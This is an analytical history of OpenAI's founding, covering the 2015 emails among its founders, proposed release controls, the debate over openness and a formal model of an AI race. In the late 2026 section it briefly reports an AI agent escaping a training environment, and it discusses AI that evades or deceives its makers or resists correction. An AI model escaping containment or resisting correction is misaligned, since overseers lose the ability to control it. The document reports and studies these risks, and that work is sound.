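Hassabis's anger is understandable, since Musk was helping to plan a competitor while he was DeepMind's host, probably without telling him. The charge that Musk used what he heard at the meeting is harder to support, because the plan for the laboratory was older than the meeting. The board may have confirmed to Musk that he could advise DeepMind but not stop it. Google had bought the whole company, and the board restored none of the influence he had lost.

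Hassabis also thought Musk's remedy was dangerous. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, and then turned to OpenAI. He wrote that making AI open source was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's post about OpenAI and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) published the message with Hassabis's name, which earlier copies had blacked out. Two years after the email, he told Metz that he still found Musk's views extreme, but he said the same of Zuckerberg's, and wanted people to use the quiet years to prepare.

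In fearing a dictatorship under Hassabis, Musk also gave too little weight to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Hassabis was an employee. Google still owned the technology in August 2026, when Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted a former Google researcher who wrote that Hassabis was no longer DeepMind's head.

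## From Altman's first email to the launch, May to December 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk a six-sentence email with the subject line "question", and Musk replied in four words. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court record.

### The argument in the first email

Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and a few lines later he was proposing a laboratory. With one step that he left unstated, his argument was:

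1. People will almost certainly develop advanced AI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. It matters who develops it first. (Altman left this unstated.)
3. It would be better if someone other than Google did.
4. Y Combinator could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers.
5. A nonprofit could hold the technology for the world and still pay its researchers like the staff of a start-up.
6. So it might be good for Y Combinator to start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

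Only the unstated step clearly comes from the literature on AI risk. It is the idea behind what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", and Altman had made much the same point in March.

The claim that nobody can stop AI has a more mixed origin. Bostrom discussed it but distrusted it as an excuse, and many investors believe that no promising invention can be stopped. Altman also asked only whether people could stop AI, not whether they could slow it down, which is much harder to rule out. In March he had wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys".

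Altman gave no reason for his claim about Google, and Musk hardly needed one. The claim does not come from Bostrom's book, the research priorities from Puerto Rico or Altman's own essays. His remaining premises, about hiring and legal structure, are judgements that reflect his job of helping to start companies.

Altman's argument for starting a laboratory depends on the claim about Google. Even with the fear of AI removed, it would still be a respectable pitch for a start-up, since the technology was coming, one company was ahead, and the talent might be willing to move. The email does not contain the word "safety", and the closest it comes is a promise to support regulation. Altman also did not consider whether another competitor might make matters worse.

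Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project is odd, because the project was a secret government programme to build a weapon and he wanted technology that "belongs to the world". He probably just meant many brilliant people working urgently in one place.

Altman may have had the project in mind for some weeks before he emailed Musk. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Brockman's testimony that while leaving Stripe he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman replied that he was too. Brockman announced his departure on 6 May, so this conversation probably came before the email. Brockman was recalling it eleven years later, and his account suited OpenAI's lawyers, since Musk was telling the jury that the idea had been his. But the account is consistent with the email, in which Altman seems to have a plan already and to want a partner.

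### "Agree on all"

Altman and Musk then spent weeks discussing their fears about who might gain control of AI, according to Fortune. On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reproduces from Musk's complaint.

The mission was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". In May Altman had wanted somebody other than Google to build it first, and he now wanted the laboratory to do so. He described individual empowerment as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", so he already thought of spreading AI widely as a way to make it safe. He added that safety, more generally, should be "a first-class requirement". Programmers call something "first-class" when they build it into a system from the start. Altman did not say what the requirement would involve, and the plan includes no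 safety team, tests or condition under which the researchers would stop.

Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, a governing group of five would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Whoever ran the research team would probably not be a member.

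Altman was thus proposing that five very rich men from the technology industry, rather than one company, should control AI. The plan had some merit, because five people can restrain one another and two of the proposed members had shown some interest in the danger. Gates had recommended Bostrom's book, and Moskovitz's foundation was helping to pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants. The five could also afford to fund a laboratory, which was presumably part of their appeal. Apart from Altman and Musk, none of them appears in the launch announcement, although Field describes an email from October in which Altman still hoped to have Gates "locked down next week".

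In his June email, Altman promised only "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, or publish for anyone to use. Musk's lawyers later alleged that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI as open source. The email is evidence against that claim, because the plan Musk accepted left undecided what would be open-sourced.

Altman asked little of Musk beyond his seat in the group, suggesting a monthly visit or even just public support, which would help with recruiting. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". He did not ask what "first-class requirement" meant or object to a race to build the first general AI.

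### The dinner at the Rosewood hotel

Altman had a plan and Musk's support, but he needed researchers. That summer he brought some of them together with Musk for dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park.

Sources differ on the month of the dinner. Timelines Wiki's chronology has July. Brockman, who was there, puts it in August on his blog. The Times history of the rivalries over AI, as carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), places it a few weeks after the July party at which Musk and Page fell out, which could mean either month but fits August better. August is more likely. If so, Musk dined with his future co-founders in the same month he hosted DeepMind's ethics board.

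In either case, the dinner took place after Altman's plan of 24 June. According to the newspaper account, the dinner "led to the creation" of OpenAI. It did lead to the formation of the team, but the idea came earlier.

Brockman names four of the guests, Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself, and mentions "a handful of others". The Times account mentions "several researchers". Brockman testified that they met to talk about AGI and that Musk arrived an hour late. He writes that each guest came with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI in a project dedicated to benefiting humanity". This summary of their vision does not mention beating Google.

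### Why Brockman and Sutskever joined

Brockman got a lift home with Altman after the dinner, and the two began recruiting. Brockman had been interested in AI since a gap year after high school, when he read Alan Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He liked the idea of writing code that could understand something its author did not. He built a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather, but found that nobody knew how to make it do much more. He gave it up to work on systems that would have a real impact.

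When Brockman left Stripe, he was looking for a role in which he could have a large effect by writing code, but he ended up looking for "a problem more important to me than my role within it". He evidently cared that the AI should be safe, since that was part of the vision that won him over, but his motive was different from fear, and he had wanted to build intelligent machines long before he met Musk. Lopatto and Lawler report his testimony that, when deciding whether to join, he worried that Musk would ask OpenAI's staff to do work for Tesla.

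Brockman wrote that he and Altman still lacked "an AI technical visionary". They wanted Sutskever, who had been in Puerto Rico. Sutskever explained his reasons for joining less fully than Brockman did. The closest he came in 2015 was in the launch announcement, which he and Brockman signed. They wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Sutskever was leaving Google, so the sentence was at least a mild criticism of his old employer. But the announcement was an advertisement written with colleagues, so it is a poor guide to what he thought in private.

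His texts to Brockman are franker, but they are about Musk. He expected Musk to spend perhaps half a day a week with the team and feared that the place would become very stressful. He added that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

The recruits also went on an offsite in Napa Valley. According to the podcast publisher Farnam Street, Brockman says the offsite produced the three-step technical plan OpenAI has followed ever since. In court he recalled a journey before the launch when the group sat in traffic for an hour and a half and barely noticed because they were having such a good time. People who join a laboratory partly because they like their colleagues and the technical problem may also believe in its mission, and they may not know which reason mattered more.

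Sutskever hesitated until the last day. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team and was cornering people at a conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12.15, with the announcement due at 1.30, Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word. He added that the team was in high spirits and joking that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Altman may have wanted to reassure Musk, his main backer, but his account is easier to believe because the researchers were turning down better pay.

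### The "second key"

While Altman was recruiting, he was also working out who would control what the laboratory made. In October he suggested to Musk that the two of them start a "Safety Board" as its first members, and that they might add three others over the following year. Field quotes him describing the board as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Under this plan, the researchers could not release a dangerous system by themselves.

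Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". He may have been thinking of danger to the world, but someone asked to make a large donation to any project might say the same.

On 20 November Altman told Musk that the two of them and Sutskever would sit on the board of YC AI, as the project was then called, and would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. In his reply, Musk said he wanted independence from Y Combinator and would have preferred an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit, but he did not comment on the safety rule. OpenAI published both emails in 2024.

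The rule would have been the most concrete result of the founders' fear of AI. It would have taken some power away from the people building the AI, in case they built something dangerous to everyone. But it covered only release, and Bostrom's central worry was a machine that escapes or deceives its makers before anyone decides to release it.

The rule about asking the board before releasing a dangerous technology is not in OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, about six weeks after Altman's email. The bylaws are included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the organisation filed with California's attorney general. They run to eleven pages and cover matters such as quorums, audits and how to give notice of a meeting by post. They also require the board or one of its committees to approve the president's pay.

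The board could still have blocked a release, because the bylaws gave it power over all the organisation's activities, but only if it found out about the release and decided to act. Altman's rule would have required the researchers to bring the release to the board. Even if the rule had been in the bylaws, the directors could have removed it, because they were the only members and only members could amend the bylaws.

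Nobody has explained why the rule disappeared. The bylaws look like a lawyer's standard form for a charity that makes grants, and OpenAI had nothing dangerous to release in January 2016, so the founders may have put the rule off. Or they may have put it only in the employment contracts. Still, they found time in the same weeks to rewrite the opening of their announcement. The form lists Musk and Altman as directors, along with Chris Clark, the president, but not Sutskever, whom Altman had meant to put on the board.

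OpenAI later gave its board a similar power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the company's restructuring, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board supposedly has the right to halt model releases.

The certificate of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, does not mention safety either. It gives OpenAI's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, and says OpenAI will seek to open-source the technology "when applicable". Field describes a trial exhibit with the same date that instead gives the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That exhibit is probably a later, amended version, because those words match the 2018 charter and do not appear in the certificate in California's files. If so, the phrase closest to Bostrom's common good principle was added after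 the founding, so it is weaker evidence that his book influenced the founders in 2015.

### Musk commits himself

In June Musk had agreed to little more than a seat in a group and an occasional visit. In November, after what he called a "great call" with Brockman, probably the one on the 22nd, he told Altman that he would give the laboratory as much of his time as was useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He expected his involvement to shock many people, but he couldn't be "lukewarm about this".

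This message ties a founder's fear of AI to a decision more directly than any other private message from these months. Musk was explaining himself to a partner who had already asked for his help, so he had little to gain by pretending. He may still have believed his motives were better than they were, as people do when they take on something exciting.

In the email, Musk expressed fear of AI and also said he wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", because the name suggested intelligence "freely available to all" and was the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wanted the laboratory to be an independent charity working for "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". He did not explain how his concern about an existential threat led to a remedy for concentrated power.

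Altman suggested the name "Axon" or something related to Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid referring to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded "too much like we are replacing humans". By 8 December they had settled on OpenAI.

### Writing the announcement

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post on 22 November. He hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral party and make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added in brackets that this was the best way to become a leading research institution, and he seems to have seen no conflict between the two aims. He cared most about how the message would sound to researchers. Musk also wanted the general public to root for the group, and he suggested a separate, longer version for recruits.

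On 8 December, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening. The table gives a rough count of how often each text refers to a danger from AI, a benefit for people in general, and sharing AI or research.

| Text | Danger | Benefit | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft | 1 (power "overly concentrated") | 2 | 1 |
| Altman's draft | 1 (AI "in the hands of the few") | 2 | 1 |
| Published opening | 1 ("safely") | 2 | 1 |
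| Whole announcement | 2 ("safely", and damage if AI is "built or used incorrectly") | 5 | 4 |

The numbers for the three openings are the same, but the dangers they describe differ. Musk and Altman both warned about the concentration of power and said nothing about accidents. They wanted to spread AI "as broadly as possible", without conditions. The published opening drops the warning about concentration and says that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Someone evidently added the safety condition in the last three days because they thought sharing AI might be dangerous.

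The sentence on OpenAI's website certainly included the word "safely" at the start. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the day after the launch, with the same wording as Conn, so someone must have removed the word later. In the 2017 registration form, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to distribute AI's "benefits" as widely and evenly as possible. A company can share the benefits of a machine without giving anyone else the machine, so this was a much smaller promise than the one in the announcement.

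The full announcement discusses danger in mild terms. It doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or the control problem, though ten months earlier Altman had called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. It says the damage human-level AI could do is "hard to fathom", but says the same of the benefits. Google appears only by implication, as a former employer. The founders were writing for AI researchers, many of whom disliked talk of doom, and the Puerto Rico letter had been worded mildly for the same readers. The mild wording is therefore weak evidence that the founders had stopped being afraid.

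MIT Technology Review noted that the launch coincided with NIPS, the field's biggest technical conference, where many of the people OpenAI wanted to hire were gathered. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well, but had "right on our side". He told them that their most important task was to recruit the best people, and did not mention safety.

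### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman spoke more openly about the danger in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published at the launch. They proposed distributing AI widely as protection, though each had a somewhat different danger in mind.

In a passage quoted by Elektor Magazine, Musk hoped for AI as an "extension of yourself", with each person in a kind of symbiosis with it, instead of "a large central intelligence that's kind of an other". He said email and phone apps already make people superhuman, and nobody thinks of them as separate beings. This is at least an attempt to deal with loss of control, since an AI that is part of a person and has no aims of its own cannot turn against that person. But an email program is safe largely because it does not plan, and the founders hoped to build something that could do almost any intellectual work. Somebody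 would still have to work out how to give such a machine its user's goals, because calling it an extension of the user doesn't do so.

Altman said that humans protect themselves against a "Dr. Evil" because most people are good and can contain the few who are not. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, and thought this far more likely to work than relying on one AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else".

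The comparison assumes that the AIs do what their owners want, that most owners are decent, that defending against an attack is not much harder than making one, and that the AIs are roughly equal in power. Brockman stated the last assumption in March 2016, when a magazine's fact-checker sent him questions about OpenAI. He proposed to answer that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he would not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the reply.

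In a Fortune column about the launch, Adam Lashinsky discussed OpenAI alongside Bostrom's warning, at that year's TED conference, about keeping a superintelligence contained. He decided to keep AI on his very long list of worries. He also agreed with a colleague who regretted that OpenAI had so many big names from technology but no policymakers or consumer advocates.

It would be hard to ensure that AIs were roughly equal if progress was as sudden as Altman had thought possible in February. The mission he described in June was to create the first general AI. A laboratory that succeeded would, at least for a while, own the single unmatched AI he was now warning about, and its directors would have to decide whether to give it away.

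## The objection that another laboratory would add to the danger

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander argued that its founders had chosen a remedy that could cause the disaster they feared. He shared their fear and told his readers to read Bostrom, so his essay is a good test of whether that fear justifies what they did.

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex begins with a parable in which some rich people in 1920 worry that one country will build the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They pay physicists to design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they send instructions to every household. But a bomb put together slightly wrong blows up half the world, and within a week such mistakes have destroyed all of it.

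### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Musk and Altman had told Levy that many AIs would protect people from a "Dr. Evil". Alexander worried more about someone he called Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't think about safety. His Dr. Good understands the danger and will test an AI for as long as it takes, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

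The argument depends on takeoff being fast and AI being hard to control. Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly and does what people want, the main question is who owns it and OpenAI's plan makes sense.

Alexander based his case for a fast takeoff mostly on evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He concluded that engineers who could build an AI as clever as a cow might need to do little more than add simulated neurons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people had roughly modern brains for most of the time between spears and nuclear weapons. They developed nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge across whole societies, which fits Hanson's picture of progress better than Alexander's.

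Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by 1 February. AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), but in November 2026, almost eleven years after the essay. By then several companies had AI systems of similar ability. Events so far have supported the founders on this point, though they don't show how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research on AI.

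Alexander illustrated the difficulty of controlling AI with Google Maps, which still occasionally sent people over a cliff after years of work by Google's engineers. Google can patch that program, but a more capable AI might not accept the patch. He wrote that people would probably refuse too if aliens arrived, said they had created humanity and had meant it to eat its children, and asked everyone to line up for the gene they had left out.

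Alexander also doubted that concentrated power was dangerous enough to justify the risk, and he would have preferred a world ruled by Larry Page to human extinction. He argued that Microsoft once seemed certain to dominate computing but lost ground to Apple and Google, and that governments tend to act against companies that become too powerful. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and in that case giving everyone the designs would be reckless.

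He was too quick here. A company could gain power gradually and with a government's help, or a government could take over the AI and use it against its own citizens. But the founders were proposing to accept more of one danger to reduce another, and they had not publicly compared the two.

### Sutskever's answer

Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes. Sutskever replied in less than an hour. He restated Alexander's argument fairly and did not dispute it. The argument was that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe one.

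Instead, he wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 as evidence that Musk had never expected OpenAI to give AGI away, and Fortune (2024) reported it the same way. It supports that claim, but it is also awkward for OpenAI, because Altman had told Levy just three weeks before the exchange that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

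The founders hid the qualification only briefly. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a magazine's fact-checker that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He wrote that OpenAI would still give away the benefits.

Sutskever's plan would keep Dr. Amoral from downloading the finished design. But it would leave OpenAI as the only owner of that design, so the founders could no longer rely on many equal AIs to keep one another in check. Sutskever did not say how OpenAI would know it was close enough to stop publishing. His reason for publishing until then was to help with hiring, which would matter to any laboratory, whether or not its staff feared AI.

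### Bostrom's paper on openness

The people who worried most about AI disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) described this disagreement within the AI safety community and thought many people were right to fear concentrated power over AGI. The institute, whose largest donor was Musk, also reposted the Slate Star Codex essay.

Krakovna mentioned a new paper by Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which later appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. Bostrom discussed OpenAI by name in the paper and considered how openness would affect the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to get whoever has powerful AI to use it for the common good.

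He worried mainly that openness would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished, a team with a year's lead has time for that, but a team with a month's lead would have to let somebody less careful go first. The same is true if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

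Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of AI, but he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw and all fail together.

Openness could even help a small group to take over if computers are already fast enough and only a last algorithm is missing, which Altman had suggested in February 2015 might be the case. In a footnote, Bostrom supposed that an AI requires several separate ideas and that each researcher has a fixed chance of finding each one. If a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given idea in some period, a team of ten has about a 65 per cent chance. When the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the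 team is about 275 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is only about 6.5 times as likely to find it.

The paper partly supports Sutskever on timing. Bostrom thought that if advanced AI was far off, anything published now would have spread by the time it mattered, so a laboratory could be open at first and secretive later without much harm. But he wrote that a promise to share "cannot serve as a credible commitment" if the laboratory can withdraw it, and much of the case for openness was that it would stop anyone from monopolising AI. He also noted that laboratories have a selfish reason to publish, since it helps them recruit the best young researchers, who want to build reputations.

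Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders, among many others, for their comments, but none of OpenAI's founders. DeepMind's founders may have influenced him, but his argument that a small lead leaves no time for safety work does not depend on who read the draft.

### A model of the race

A laboratory that kept all its work secret would still be another competitor. In his book, Bostrom shows why this matters with a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice*, an October 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

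Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

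Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it could expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth it as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose

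s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 0.4. If a new laboratory enters as a close second and cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8. The newcomer causes this by making the leader afraid of losing, even if it never wins or does anything reckless itself.

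In this version of the model, a newcomer that stayed far behind would make no difference, because the leader watches only the team in second place. By that reasoning, OpenAI did not add to the danger in 2016, when Musk compared it to the Puppy Bowl, but began to do so as it succeeded.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the report's formulas, when e is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

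| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team raises the danger in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was closest to AI research in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. But they also found that extra teams reduce the danger if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

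In the report's model, the OpenAI founders' fear of Google's power makes a loss of control more likely. The report gives every team the same enmity, e, but in the calculation above the second team's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. If the newcomer is only 0.1 behind but has an e of 0.1, because it would be almost as happy for the leader to succeed, the leader can still choose complete safety. If the newcomer thinks the leader's success would be a catastrophe, the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead. Musk told his colleagues that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

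### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the danger the founders cared about most in their dealings with Google, that a company would build an obedient AI and use it to dominate the world. In the model, that outcome is a success because no "AI-disaster" has occurred. Someone who thinks such domination is almost as bad as extinction could accept the model and still want a competitor.

The model also assumes that all teams take disaster equally seriously and are equally good at preventing it. Suppose instead that the leader doesn't believe in the danger and would choose a safety level of 0.1 however far ahead it was. A more careful newcomer that overtook it with a safety level of 0.5 would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.9 to 0.5. This is the best argument for OpenAI, but it works only if the leader is careless and the newcomer wins. DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics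 board and had warned Musk about AI, so it was far from obvious that they were careless, though their employer, Google, might have been.

In the model, safety also does nothing but slow a laboratory down, whereas a real laboratory can discover better methods of control and share them with its rivals. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was almost entirely good. On the other hand, the model leaves out when AI arrives. A new laboratory that brings in money and talent might make everyone finish sooner, with less time for research on control.

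Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust, much as Bostrom's book did. Nobody is known to have proposed in 2015 that OpenAI's founders join DeepMind or try to reform it from within, although Musk was already on its ethics board.

### The founders' best reply

The founders could answer that AI would be developed whatever they did, that a single leader answerable to nobody was worse than several competitors, and that a laboratory that took safety seriously could set standards for the others.

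Altman's premise that AI could not be stopped was plausible in 2015, when Google, Facebook and Baidu were all spending heavily on it. But even if the premise was true, one more laboratory could still affect how soon AI arrived or how carefully people built it.

The second claim depends partly on what DeepMind was like. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, wrote in 2024 that most of what the founders' emails said about it was "absolute rubbish" and that its staff were simply scientists trying to do good (The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) added the statement to its report on the emails). He was defending his old colleagues. Even if he was right about them, good scientists can work for a company that has too much power, which was the founders' better argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*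 (2024), they believed a nonprofit was the most trustworthy organisation to build and safeguard AGI.

The hope of setting standards is the most attractive part of the reply, because a laboratory without advanced AI has little influence over those that have it. The evidence is mixed. Axios reported that OpenAI came to see wide release as the safest course, since people could get used to the technology and find its flaws early. This is a serious argument about safety, and it also serves the company's commercial interests. The same article included a complaint that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

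Almost any founder could also give the same reply. Bostrom observed in a footnote that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-conscious whether or not they are. DeepMind's founders believed this about themselves before OpenAI's did. Amodei's Anthropic and Musk's xAI came later. If each founder starts a laboratory because they distrust the existing ones, the number of competitors keeps growing, even if every founder is sincere.

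### Whether OpenAI made the race worse

Yudkowsky has been the harshest critic of the founding. In a remark that the quotation collection Quotewise reproduces without a date, he says that people held a conference about the risk of AI disaster and that OpenAI came out of it, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He says the founders were worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knows how to build it safely.

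He is wrong, or at least too simple, about the conference, since Altman was not there and its published documents contain no proposal for a laboratory. His complaint about the diagnosis, which is the same as Alexander's, is stronger. The founders' emails about DeepMind support it, because they are much more about who would win than about how anyone would control the result.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, the founders' reply fails, because a careful laboratory would be no safer than a careless one and a new laboratory could only hasten the disaster. Their argument requires great confidence that nobody will solve the control problem in time. Anyone who thinks the chance of disaster depends on how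 careful the developers are has to ask what Google would have done on its own.

The race was under way before OpenAI was founded. Google and Facebook had bid against each other for DeepMind two years earlier, and researchers' pay was already rising. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competing teams were moving faster than anyone had expected, so he thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation", in which Dr. Good gambled on getting ahead so that at least some safety research could happen.

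However, OpenAI very probably did speed up the race. It gave leading researchers another place to work, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed the industry that there was a huge market for such systems. Another company might have done the same a year or two later. By Bostrom's reasoning, that delay would have been valuable if people had used it to work on control.

The founding may also have reduced trust between Musk and DeepMind's founders, who had worked together on the Puerto Rico conference less than a year earlier. It is hard to say how much they would have cooperated otherwise, because Musk already distrusted Google before the conference.

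### Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nearly eleven years after OpenAI's launch, Altman and Brockman asked AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their machines could become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave their belief that people should remain in control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence.

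They proposed setting the limits relative to human ability and raising them as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

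The proposal sounds more like Altman's essays of early 2015 than like OpenAI's launch. Altman was again asking for restraint, this time with Brockman. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. In saying so, they rejected an assumption that had made wide distribution look safe. Musk's picture of AI as an extension of each person's will does not fit easily with a machine that its owner cannot understand.

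They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In his first email to Musk, Altman had started from the premise that nobody could stop AI. A shared limit makes sense only if developers can stop, or at least wait for one another.

The change was not sudden. The Decoder reported an earlier statement in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the public to decide the limits of superintelligent systems democratically. The old argument also persisted. In 2026 OpenAI still called a world of broadly distributed power "the safer future", almost the phrase Altman had used to Musk in June 2015. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) warned that a small group might hold power. The November proposal itself lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition.

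Constantin reports OpenAI's argument that without shared rules cautious laboratories would fall behind, which is close to the argument in the race model. The company had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and said this had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence against the strongest form of Bostrom's worry, that close competition makes stopping impossible, but it supports the weaker form, that a laboratory loses ground to competitors by stopping.

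Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had at least accepted the principle in public, but a moving limit that nobody enforces would not change the leader's choice in a race. Landymore found it absurd that the head of one of the largest laboratories was worried about the speed of AI.

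Hours before the proposal appeared, Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

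## Pay, funding and commercial prospects in 2015

Someone with no fear of AI might have started a laboratory in 2015 to get rich. DeepMind's founders had shown this was possible by selling Google a young company with little to offer except research. OpenAI's founders chose a legal form that prevented them from making money this way.

### What a nonprofit ruled out

The founders set OpenAI up as a Delaware nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. Such an organisation has no shareholders, so nobody owns a stake that might rise in value, and it must keep any surplus for its charitable purpose. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" and share any patents with the world.

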